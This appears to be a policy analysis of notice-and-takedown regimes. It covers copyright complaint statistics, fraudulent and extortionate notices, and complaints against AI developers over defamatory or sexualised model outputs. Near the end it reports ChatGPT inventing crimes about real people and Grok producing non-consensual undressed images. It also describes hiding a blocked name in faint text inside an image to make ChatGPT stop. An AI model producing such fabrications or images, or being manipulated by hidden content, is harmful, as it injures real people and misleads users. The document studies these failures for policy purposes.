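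Seng used software to check about three million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015, far more than Urban's team checked, but less thoroughly. At least 5.5% lacked a description of the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained an empty request, the wrong site or a dead link. These are minimum figures for faults of form, such as blank fields, because software can't recognise a parody. The legal blog Written Description (2015) discussed an estimate that about 5% of reported links were blank or broken. It remarked that readers would find this high or low depending on what they already thought of copyright owners.

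### From hundreds of notices to billions

Erickson and Kretschmer report that Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005. It now receives more requests than that every five seconds.

| Period | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 to August 2005 | Notices to Google | 734 |
| 2011 | Requests to Google | 3.8 million |
| 2013 | Requests to Google | 226 million |
| 2015 | Requests to Google | 565 million |
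| 2025 | Links reported to Google Search | More than 5 billion |
| January to 28 November 2026 | Links reported to Google Search | 5.25 billion |

The number of notices grew much more slowly than the number of requests. By Seng's totals, the average notice contained about 30 requests in 2011 and about 430 in 2015. Google had introduced web forms, bulk submission and a programme for trusted senders, all of which made requests easier to send. By 2013, members of that programme sent more than 95% of the requests.

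The forms improved the formalities of notices more than their substance. A form can block a notice that lacks an email address, and Urban and colleagues found few missing signatures or declarations. But senders failed to identify the copyrighted works and the alleged copies more often than in the 2006 study.

In 2025, copyright owners reported about 14 million links to Google Search every day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Manually checking each link for 30 seconds would take almost 15,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. TorrentFreak assumes that an algorithm approves requests unless it detects a clear problem. Senders still mistakenly report Wikipedia entries, newspaper articles and government websites. Google usually catches these errors when the site is well known, but a small website is less likely to be recognised.

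Google removed about 54% of the links that senders reported in 2025 and took no action on about 3%. Another 8% were duplicates. The remaining 35% were not in Google's index, so there was nothing to remove. Excluding duplicates and links not in the index, Google removed about 95%, close to the old rate of 97.5%.

Google puts reported links that are not in its index on a blocklist so that they will not appear in future results. By November 2026, these made up 54% of reported links, according to Van der Sar in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Most of the recent growth comes from Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. The complaint procedure has thus partly become a filter that blocks pages before anyone can find them through Google. If the law gave AI developers a complaint duty, large copyright owners might send them long lists of things to block in advance.

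Van der Sar counts 21.3 billion links reported up to 28 November 2026. Such totals are a poor measure of piracy because a few senders file most of the reports. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, sent about 3.2 billion of the 5 billion reports in 2025. For most of late September 2026 it reported almost exactly 10 million links a day. From 2 to 6 October it reported no more than 25,000 a day, for unknown reasons.

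This concentration also makes it risky to apply the 2013 error rate of 4.2% today. At that rate, 5 billion requests a year would include 210 million mismatches. But Link-Busters mostly reports links to a small group of pirate libraries, where nearly any link is likely to be infringing, and TorrentFreak considers Link-Busters' record good.

### YouTube and the meaning of a low dispute rate

YouTube's main system, Content ID, works without notices. Copyright owners supply recordings, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or collects its advertising revenue for the owner, depending on what the owner chose in advance. Owners chose to collect the revenue for more than 90% of claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Most mistaken claims therefore take income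 from the uploader but leave the video online.

Copyright owners made roughly 2.5 billion claims on YouTube in 2025. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them, or nearly 13 million, and won 67% of the disputes. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), takes these figures from YouTube's transparency report.

An uploader can win a dispute without a neutral person examining the claim. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the uploader wins if the claimant drops the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues mention a small study of 29 disputed claims in which the claimants approved eight disputes and let the other 21 claims expire. Some of those claimants may have been wrong, and others may not have thought a valid claim worth pursuing.

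A low dispute rate might suggest that the other 99.49% of claims were correct. But people dispute a claim only if they notice it, understand it and think the effort worthwhile. Let *d* be the share of claims that uploaders dispute, *s* the share of those disputes in which the claim really was wrong, and *q* the share of all wrong claims that uploaders dispute. The error rate is then

*e* = *ds* / *q*.

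With *d* at 0.51% and *s* at 67%, *ds* is 0.34%. If everyone with a wrong claim against them objected, that would be the error rate, which amounts to 8.5 million wrong claims a year. If one in ten objected, the error rate would be 3.4%, and if one in fifty did, it would be 17%. The share who object, *q*, can't be calculated from YouTube's figures, so the system could be very accurate or rather bad.

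*q* may be low because most videos earn little, so an uploader may lose only a few cents, and because the copyright owner can respond to repeated objections with a formal removal request, which puts a strike on the channel if it succeeds. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones. The difference may mean that people make more mistakes than the software, or only that they tend to claim videos whose uploaders care more.

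To measure errors without relying on disputes, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because information about who owned the rights was incomplete or unverified. YouTube does not require owners to say when a copyright expires. Of the music it should have flagged, the system caught about 90% of the works that major record labels represent, but only about half of the others.

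The researchers chose the music, so nearly half is not the error rate for all of YouTube's claims. If most users upload recent hits, most claims will be correct even if the system handles old or free music badly. But the test does show that people who upload old or free music can face many wrong claims even when the overall dispute rate is low.

Uploaders are more likely to object when they lose the whole video. In the first half of 2021, they sent counter-notices against 8.9% of formal removals, according to *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a commentary on the company's figures. That is well below the 34% of people in Penney's survey who said they would challenge a mistaken removal, although many of the actual removals were presumably correct. Complainants sue in response to fewer than 1% of counter-notices, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims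 Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. Some of those who didn't sue must have had weak claims, but a lawsuit also costs far more than most videos are worth.

### Hate speech and other unlawful content in Europe

Outside copyright, complaints come mainly from individuals, and hosts reject many more of them. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove plainly unlawful posts, and usually a week for less obvious ones. Companies risked fines of up to €50 million and had to publish figures on the complaints they received.

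In the first half of 2018, YouTube received about 215,000 complaints under the law and removed or blocked 27% of the items. Twitter received about 265,000 and acted on 11%. Facebook counted only 1,704 items and removed 21% of them. Its total was low partly because its complaint form was hard to find, and in 2019 German authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the fear that heavy fines make hosts delete everything. The law mainly punished systematic failures, so ignoring one valid complaint cost a company very little. In the earlier notation, *L* was small for each item even though the maximum fine was large. But we cannot tell from the removal rates how many decisions were right. A company that rejected 89% of complaints may have received mostly bad ones, or may have left much unlawful material online.

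The EU's Digital Services Act produces far more data. Since 2023, the largest platforms have had to file an entry in a public database explaining each decision to restrict content, and other platforms followed in 2024. The companies attribute the great majority of these decisions to their own terms of service, not to a breach of the law. The entries state the type of content and whether software made the decision, but do not include the post, so researchers cannot check whether the removal was correct. Platforms file no entry when they reject a complaint, so researchers cannot use the database to measure under-removal either.

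### Material that stays up or comes back

Researchers know less about under-removal than about over-removal, partly because an archive of complaints contains nothing about material that no one reported. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that an investigator who looked for under-removal directly found unauthorised films and clips on YouTube with more than 250 million views in total. Many had been uploaded between July 2024 and May 2025. More than 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* there. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that figure doesn't measure how much the filter missed.

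Over-removal and under-removal can happen on the same site. While those films stayed online, lawful parodies had been disappearing from YouTube for years. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012, many of which should have qualified for a copyright exception. After four years, 40.8% were gone. Copyright notices accounted for about a third of these removals, or about 13% of all the parodies.

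Even a correct removal may not last. Copyright owners call this the "whack-a-mole" problem, and they fairly complain that the 2016 study paid little attention to it. In Google's figures for 2026, Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, appears among the ten most reported sites under three different addresses. Senders reported between 83 million and 85 million links at each address, and Google removed at least 90% of them in each case. The nearly equal totals suggest that the senders were reporting much the same collection three times. They reported about 250 million links in all, and the site's operators can undo the effect of the removals by registering another address.

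## Misuse of complaints, and testimony from people inside the system

A lawsuit or leak sometimes reveals who sent a notice and why. This can distinguish fraud from an honest mistake, which a count of questionable notices cannot do. Some senders use copyright complaints to hide news about themselves, and others use them to hurt a competitor or demand money.

### Back-dated copies

One common trick makes the original author look like the thief:

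1. Someone copies a critical article onto another website, with a false author's name and a date earlier than the original's.
2. He reports the original to its host, or to a search engine, as the infringing copy.
3. The company compares the two pages, sees the same words and a later date on the real article, and removes it.
4. He deletes the copy, so that neither version is left.

*The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) describes how a copyright complaint forced Daniel Sánchez, a reporter for the small Mexican news site Página 66, to take down an article. In January 2018, Sánchez had reported links between a surveillance company that worked for the state government and cases of corruption and tax fraud. Callers who said they were lawyers asked him to delete the story. Later, an email signed by the "Compliance Department" of the European Union told him that it broke European privacy law. He refused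 to remove it. In January 2020, somebody sent a copyright complaint to Digital Ocean, the American company that hosted the site, with a link to a back-dated copy of the article. Digital Ocean told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the whole website. He appealed without success and took it down. To continue, he would have had to appear in court in Arizona, which neither he nor the press-freedom groups he contacted could afford.

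The explanation came from nearly 50,000 leaked documents from Eliminalia, a Spanish "reputation management" firm with about 1,500 current and former clients. The founder of the surveillance company's parent group had paid Eliminalia more than €12,000 to remove 13 articles and some search results. Another Mexican client paid €110,000 and listed about 300 articles, or roughly €370 each. The man whose name appeared on the complaint against Sánchez said someone had used it without his consent. Eliminalia's lawyers called the reporters' questions partial and did not answer them.

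Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* examined 92 of Eliminalia's copyright requests from May 2019 to March 2021, many sent under false names. Qurium, a nonprofit that hosts independent news sites, says the firm was using back-dated copies by 2017.

Other people use the trick too. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a researcher at the Lumen archive, found nearly 34,000 notices that seemed to rely on it. They came from 30 senders and targeted 550 domain names, mostly news sites. The 34,000 figure counts attempts, because Lumen has no information about a notice beyond its text. Rueckert reports that Tewari found over 300 articles that the tactic had removed. The two figures can't be combined into a success rate, because many notices may have targeted the same article.

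A host could often expose a back-dated copy by looking up both pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated snapshots of websites, but Section 512 doesn't require this. A host that looks only at the two pages can't tell the fraud from a genuine case. The victims usually spot it at once. Writer Beware's *The Case of the Purloined Blog Post* describes a post published on 28 September 2018 and a stolen copy dated 3 September. The false notice got the original post taken down temporarily.

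### Rivals, ransoms and removals for hire

According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), two men in Vietnam used at least 65 accounts to report more than 117,000 web pages, many of them belonging to rival T-shirt shops. They claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Lakers, among others. Where Google's form asked for a company name, they sometimes typed "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". Google still removed a significant number of the pages. One large retailer lost more than $5 million in sales around the 2022 holidays, and Google lost $2 million to $3 million in advertising revenue.

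Google's lawyers stressed that the law relies on the honesty of people who complain. The case also shows how little Google checked, since anyone who read a notice from "TESTTT" would have had doubts. The defendants never came to court, and nobody tested Google's account of events. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, Judge Davila (2024) permanently banned them from sending false notices and from opening Google accounts. Google originally sued for damages as well, but sought no money in its request for this default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

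YouTube closes a channel after three copyright strikes. In a 2019 lawsuit, it alleged that Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, extorted well-known players of the game Minecraft by filing false claims against them, then threatening another unless they paid him. He asked for $150 to $300 through PayPal, or $75 to $200 in bitcoin, according to Engadget (2019). YouTube also accused him of abusing the system to carry out a "swatting" attack, in which a false emergency call sends armed police to someone's home. A counter-notice gives the complainant the address needed for such an attack. Brady settled within about two months. He apologised, admitted to dozens of false notices and agreed to pay $25,000, which YouTube promised to a nonprofit, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2019).

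By 2026 people were selling removals as a service. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, lost its YouTube channel after complaints about three videos, one of them about a politician's wife and her luxury handbags. A reporter posing as a customer wrote to the email address on the complaint. The man who answered said he worked from India and charged $3,000 to $5,000. He confirmed that he had "terminated" Monitori's channel, and when the reporter identified herself, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel.

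A Florida lawsuit alleges that a similar seller filed complaints against a publisher of dog-breed photo books on behalf of its rival. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* reports that the seller then offered to drop the complaints and name his client if the publisher took its pages offline for 30 hours, which would let him collect his fee.

Some notices succeed even when they are carelessly made. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) covers a complaint against the trade publication Press Gazette, which had investigated Clickout Media, a company that promotes casinos through search results. The notice claimed that the investigation had copied an article in The Verge "word for word", but Techdirt points out that the Verge article was about something else. In June 2026 another notice, citing an unrelated Reddit post, got a second Press Gazette story about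 the company removed from Google's results. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that both stories were missing from the results for a few days and that Google never told Press Gazette. The entity named on the second notice, whose real identity is unknown, had filed more than 10,000 requests.

### Notices from software

Automation makes careless complaints easier to file. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that a business can now send 1,000 claims and count it as a win if ten succeed.

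WordPress.com, which reads notices by hand, recently rejected 86% of them, according to AI Productivity's *WordPress.com Rejects 86% of DMCA Notices as AI-Powered Abuse Surges*. One sender was Enforcity, a company that offers to remove leaked pictures for people who sell their own on the subscription site OnlyFans. Its notices listed empty pages and searches that returned no results. WordPress.com complained repeatedly from September 2025. Enforcity paused by late January 2026 and then resumed, saying it had refined its process. Its customers may well have real leaks, and they are badly served if hosts come to distrust its notices.

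AI companies can also be the ones claiming ownership. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes a company founded in 2025 that claimed a musician's five-year-old recording. The company could own the recording only if it had bought the rights, but the musician could not reach a human being to point this out.

These cases prove that people can use bogus notices to remove news stories. They are weak evidence of how many people do so, because journalists hear mainly from victims who noticed and fought back, and they prefer outrageous stories. Waugh mentions an estimate that bogus notices have targeted a third of journalists who work in exile or in the global south, but gives no details of the sample. Google says that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a good record. Even if that is true, thousands of news stories could still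 disappear, because Google handles billions of requests a year.

A duty for AI companies to act on complaints would attract the same people. The surveillance company in Sánchez's article could have told a chatbot's developer that accurate answers about the company's contract were false, and asked the developer to block the company's name.

### Why the penalty for false claims is weak

Congress wrote section 512(f) to deter this kind of conduct. A victim who sues must prove that the sender knowingly misrepresented the claim, that the host relied on the false statement, and that this caused a loss. Under this wording, a host that spots a false notice and refuses it can't recover the cost of checking.

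The hardest part to prove is that the complainant knew the complaint was false. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a website had advertised full-length films for download, and the studios' association complained without trying to download one. The owner said the site had none. A federal appeals court held that an honest belief that the site infringed copyright was enough and that the association did not have to investigate fully.

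In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, the same court considered a notice that Universal had sent YouTube about Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her small son dancing to a Prince song. The court ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, but that the owner's belief that the use is unlawful need only be honest, not reasonable. An owner who briefly considers fair use and honestly reaches an unreasonable conclusion is therefore legally safer than one who never considers it.

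A federal court in Massachusetts took this further in 2026. Channel 781 News, a volunteer journalism group in Waltham, had posted short excerpts of recorded city government meetings. Copyright complaints temporarily shut down its YouTube channel. According to EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), the court accepted that a complainant may rely on its own belief even if it is unreasonable and self-serving. EFF represents Channel 781 and plans to appeal.

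Software further complicates the question of whether the sender knew a claim was false, because a program has no beliefs. A person has to sign each notice and is in theory liable for it, but according to Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* (2024), "probably not much" will happen to the signer. A signer who never looked at the page can say they didn't know the claim was false.

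Few victims have won money. Google warns on its complaint form that one company paid more than $100,000 after targeting material protected by fair use. The company is presumably Diebold, a voting machine maker that tried to suppress embarrassing internal emails and lost in court in 2004. In 2015 a court awarded about $25,000, mostly legal fees, to a blogger and the company behind WordPress.com, but the defendant did not appear in court. In *Guy Who Tried To Extort YouTubers With Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019), Techdirt hoped that facts as blatant as Brady's might revive section 512(f), but he settled quickly, so no court ruled on them.

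The damages also favor copyright owners, who can win up to $150,000 per work without proving any loss. The victim of a false notice can recover only proven losses and legal costs. If a seller who charges $3,000 to $5,000 per removal usually had to pay $25,000 when caught, he would still make money unless his chance of having to pay for any one job was above 12% to 20%, depending on his fee.

It is reasonable to protect honest mistakes, because courts disagree about fair use and a photographer who risked a lawsuit over every misjudgement might not complain at all. But that reasoning doesn't cover someone who sends a notice without opening the page. As a middle course, the law could punish recklessness as well as deliberate lies. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017), in *Notice and takedown*, suggest changing the threshold for misrepresentation, putting notices under penalty of perjury, and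 reforming statutory damages.

None of these changes would do much about an anonymous seller abroad. Checking the sender's identity would, but it would also deter frightened victims, as X's demand for identification may have done. EFF objects that the NO FAKES bill on digital likenesses repeats an old weakness by requiring proof of a "knowing" lie. The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice process.

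### Why hosts remove material they have doubts about

For their 2016 study, Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed people at 29 online services and six large senders of notices. Fifteen of the services had fewer than 100 employees. The researchers started with the 100 most popular websites in the United States and asked participants to recommend others, so the group is varied but not representative.

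Most of the services read their notices. Nine of the 29 received fewer than 100 a year, and only nine had adopted automated processing or measures beyond what the law requires, such as filters. Only a minority, therefore, were small hosts that delete everything without review, although four services said they removed 100% of what people reported.

Reading a notice often made no difference to the result, because most hosts removed material even when they were unsure about the claim. One company had a board to review hard cases and described each refusal as "betting the company". Another sometimes asked senders to withdraw complaints about what looked like fair use, but removed the material if they said no.

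This partly confirms the economic model in which a host compares the cost of keeping an item with the cost of deleting it. The final decisions fit the model, but hosts spent more on review than it predicts. As many as 15 people at one large company might examine a single difficult request. Staff said they felt obliged to resist abuse, and that users would leave a service that didn't defend them.

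Several hosts had learned to check notices from first-time senders more closely, because those senders made the most mistakes. This makes sense for copyright, where professional companies send most of the valid complaints. It would disadvantage the colleague in the nudification example, who has probably never sent a notice before.

Users very rarely objected. Only one participant, host or sender, reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many had none. Hosts said that users found the legal language threatening and were afraid of being sued. One host described cases in which allegedly abusive men complained about their former wives' pictures to get the women's addresses. Some hosts were also nervous about putting material back.

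Jon Penney surveyed users, whose side is missing from the interviews, and only about a third said they would challenge a mistaken removal. He was studying the "chilling effect", in which people give up lawful speech because they fear legal trouble. His results fit what the hosts described.

Interviews are good evidence of why people act as they do, but people like to explain themselves flatteringly. Urban and colleagues promised confidentiality to reduce this problem, and many participants did contradict the public positions that suited them, but nobody else can check the transcripts. The researchers also didn't interview anyone who had received a notice, any obvious abusers, or any producers of pornography, who are among the most aggressive senders.

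### Why copyright owners find the system futile

The notice senders in the study relied on takedown but did not expect it to stop piracy. Some pirate sites change their links automatically, so removing one may help only briefly. Large companies can respond with software, and they accept that working at that scale causes some errors. Individuals often can't respond this way. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she spent "countless hours" trying to remove her music, mostly without success.

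Notice senders also see a problem with counter-notices, because the threat of a federal lawsuit frightens ordinary users with a good case but does not deter foreign pirates. One enforcement agent described a Ukrainian teenager who uploads a new film and then swears that he owns the worldwide rights. The studio has ten days to sue him in Ukraine, or the film goes back up. Another sender had received seven counter-notices in two years, after sending Google almost 9,000 notices. Two resulted from the sender's own errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites whose operators knew the sender would never sue them there.

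The U.S. Copyright Office's 2020 report on section 512 largely sided with copyright owners. The Office concluded that the balance Congress intended had tilted against them, mainly because courts had been too generous to hosts, for example about what counts as knowing of infringement and when to close a repeat infringer's account. It asked Congress to clarify such points but did not recommend compulsory filters. The report is mostly legal analysis, informed by public comments and hearings. The Office judged the system by what Congress wanted in 1998 rather than by how many removals were right or wrong. The Supreme Court's ruling for Cox has since moved the law further in the direction the Office criticized.

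Witnesses who sided with hosts gave the Senate a different account. Rives testified that the system was "largely working well", apart from abuse that nobody could effectively curb, and that most services saw very little infringement. Tushnet, a law professor, also said that people use invalid notices for extortion and against political speech. She warned that a law written for Google, Facebook and foreign pirate sites would destroy smaller services, which can't afford filters and mostly don't need them.

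## Complaints about what deployed models say and show

AI companies also receive complaints, some of which have become public since 2023. These public complaints are the most direct evidence on whether notice-and-takedown would work for AI. They are individual cases rather than counts, so they can show what goes wrong after a complaint but not how often. They also overrepresent people who could hire a lawyer or write a newspaper column.

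### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case. Hood had worked at the company involved, an arm of Australia's central bank, but his lawyers said he was the one who had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). He gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error or face a lawsuit. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI ended the dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT would stop working whenever Hood's name came up.

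Few people noticed until late November 2024, when users found that the name "David Mayer" had the same effect. They soon found several more such names. The model could still write them, but a separate filter checked its answers, and when it found one of the names, it replaced the text with an error message and ended the conversation.

| Name | Known history before the block | Last reported state |
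|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue in 2023 | Still blocked in December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote in 2023 about an invented harassment claim, but did not sue | Still blocked in April 2025 |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection lawyer | Explained publicly how to request deletion under EU privacy law | Still blocked in December 2024 |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | No known complaint | Still blocked in December 2024 |
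| David Faber, television presenter | No known complaint | Still blocked in December 2024 |
| David Mayer | No known complaint, and many people have the name | Unblocked in early December 2024 |

Only Hood's case has a documented link between a complaint and a block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* considers the explanations for the other names speculation, and notes that Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue OpenAI, was not on the list. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that OpenAI first said ChatGPT sometimes withholds information to protect people's privacy, then said a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The latest date in the table comes from MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that asked ChatGPT about Turley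 several times and got the same error message.

Blocking a name removes far more than the material complained about. Hood objected to one false story, but the filter also hid the true one, in which he exposed the bribery. Turley (2024) wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that OpenAI had never contacted him and had corrected the error by erasing him. When the Indian news site deleted 15 comments over a complaint about one, the damage was limited to a single page. A name block affects every conversation where the name appears, including a teacher's request to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer.

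Other people could also exploit the filter. The engineer Riley Goodside hid Mayer's name in faint letters inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

The filter was also too narrow. It did not apply to OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build products on its models, so a false story about Hood could still have appeared in another company's chatbot. OpenAI earned next to nothing from answers about one Australian mayor, so a crude block was cheaper than a careful correction. Economic theory predicts this kind of over-removal when companies become liable on notice, and here the threat of a single lawsuit was enough to produce it.

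### Privacy complaints in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and the Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule to demand corrections to models. In 2024 it complained about a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data, only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

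The group's second case is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and ChatGPT answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results. Ireland's regulator took the lead that June. According to noyb's case page, the case was still pending about 20 months after filing.

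ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by the time noyb complained. The group attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet, which gave it current information about Holmen. If so, a product change unrelated to his complaint fixed the problem, and the old answer may return when the chatbot replies without searching. People can request a more thorough fix through a privacy complaint than through a takedown notice, but nearly two years without a decision is very slow compared with the 48 hours that American platforms now have to remove an intimate image.

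### What American defamation suits say about notice

The radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes three separate grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss.

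Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. At least in Georgia, then, general knowledge that a model makes errors is not enough to prove negligence. Walters had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, so he could not recover punitive damages.

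Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained repeatedly before he sued Google. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him, but two months later she told him she couldn't help and had resigned. His lawsuit says Google's legal department received two letters, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. It lists 22 false statements that Google's AI generated from 14 August on, including invented rape accusations and a criminal record.

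In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The judge reasoned that the responsible people might have learned of the falsehoods from the letters and done nothing. A specific complaint can thus supply the knowledge that was missing in Walters's case.

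The ruling is only a first step, because at this stage Delaware law requires only that Starbuck could possibly succeed. The judge had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they identified. She also let Starbuck rely on answers in which the AI "admitted" that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed it to harm him. These answers are poor evidence, because a model that invents criminal convictions can also invent a user count.

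At a later stage, Starbuck must show that the individuals responsible for the output acted with malice, not just that somebody at Google received his letters. If courts apply this requirement strictly, a company might be safer from liability when complaints never reach its engineers, which is the opposite of what a complaint duty should encourage.

The case of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, shows the limits of any duty that starts with a complaint. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had seen claims in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. No such lawsuit existed. The company sued Google in March 2025 and put its damages for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move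 the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide who is right.

Techdirt argues that liability should fall on anyone who publishes AI output without checking it. That rule would work for a careless journalist, but Wolf River's customers published nothing. They read an answer and took their business elsewhere, and the company could not complain about a falsehood it had not yet heard of.

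### Grok's undressed pictures

In the largest episode so far, in late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and the resulting images included women and children. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found the tool was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. At 2,000 an hour, users would make 96,000 images in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows for removing the first one.

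The company's responses came in this order:

1. X had at first offered image generation and editing free, with daily limits.
2. By 9 January 2026, Grok told users on X that they needed a paid subscription. The separate Grok app still made pictures without one, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
3. On 14 January, after California had opened an investigation, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to paying users too.
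4. In the same statement, X said it would stop users from generating such pictures of real people "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as the broadcaster DW quotes it.

Lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective". It leaves the capability in place and makes it something the company sells. Payment may still deter some people, because it gives the company a way to identify them. Channels Television's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reports that X kept the paywall as an "extra layer of protection".

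The measures of 14 January were output controls. They applied to everyone using Grok on X, whether or not the person in the photograph had complained, so the colleague in the nudification example would not have had to find the picture first. The restriction on generating new pictures also explicitly depended on local law, which supports the view that companies respond to legal risk. However, X's statement is evidence of what the company promised and doesn't show how well the blocks worked.

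Lawsuits followed, including one that an unnamed plaintiff filed against xAI in federal court in California on 23 January. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees the case as a sign that defamation by implication may extend from text to AI-made pictures. Such a claim rests on what a picture suggests, for example that a woman really posed for it. Later in the year, legislators in the EU and Minnesota passed their bans on nudification, and xAI challenged Minnesota's ban.

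### What it means to remove something from a model

A host that accepts a complaint deletes a file. A developer has several possible repairs, and the more thorough ones tend to cost more.

A programmer can block a string by adding a name or phrase to a list. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but the filter matches text without regard to meaning. It stops a harmless question about another person named David Mayer, and it misses a description such as "the mayor in the banknote case".

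A developer can add a classifier, a second model that judges what an answer or picture contains. It can catch prohibited content even when the wording changes. Someone has to collect training examples, and the classifier has to run on every answer. Classifiers work much better for nudity, which is visible in the picture, than for defamation, which depends on whether a statement is true. A sentence accusing a mayor of bribery reads the same whether he took the bribe or reported it. When a system writes its answer from web pages, a checking program can at least compare the answer with those pages.

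In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on correct answers to questions about the person. This changes the parameters, so the correction also reaches companies that use the updated model through an API. The developer must then test whether the training has made other answers worse. It must also test questions that were not in the new data, because a model can learn to answer "Who is Brian Hood?" correctly and still get "Which Australian mayors have been in prison?" wrong.

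A developer can respond to a complaint by removing the offending material from the data and retraining the model from scratch. One training run can take months, so no developer could do this for each complaint. It also may not help, because many false stories have no source to remove. Heise online reports that ChatGPT falsely described a former court reporter as a criminal, confusing him with the people in his articles. Deleting those articles from the data would remove accurate journalism, and the same confusion could arise from other articles.

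A repaired answer can come back because a model does not store it as a sentence. It generates text from probabilities, one piece at a time, and different questions lead to different probabilities. Suppose a repair reduces the chance of a false claim from one answer in ten to one in a thousand. That prevents 99% of the repetitions. But if 1,000 people ask, the chance that at least one of them still gets the claim is

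1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%.

Starbuck's list shows how one falsehood can take many forms. Nine of the 22 statements accuse him of sexual misconduct, involving a minor, the music industry, a youth group and pornographic films. A filter built from the first of these would probably have missed some of the others. The claim that he took part in the Capitol riot appears four times in 13 days, but Google may not have attempted any repair in that period, so the list is not evidence that repairs fail.

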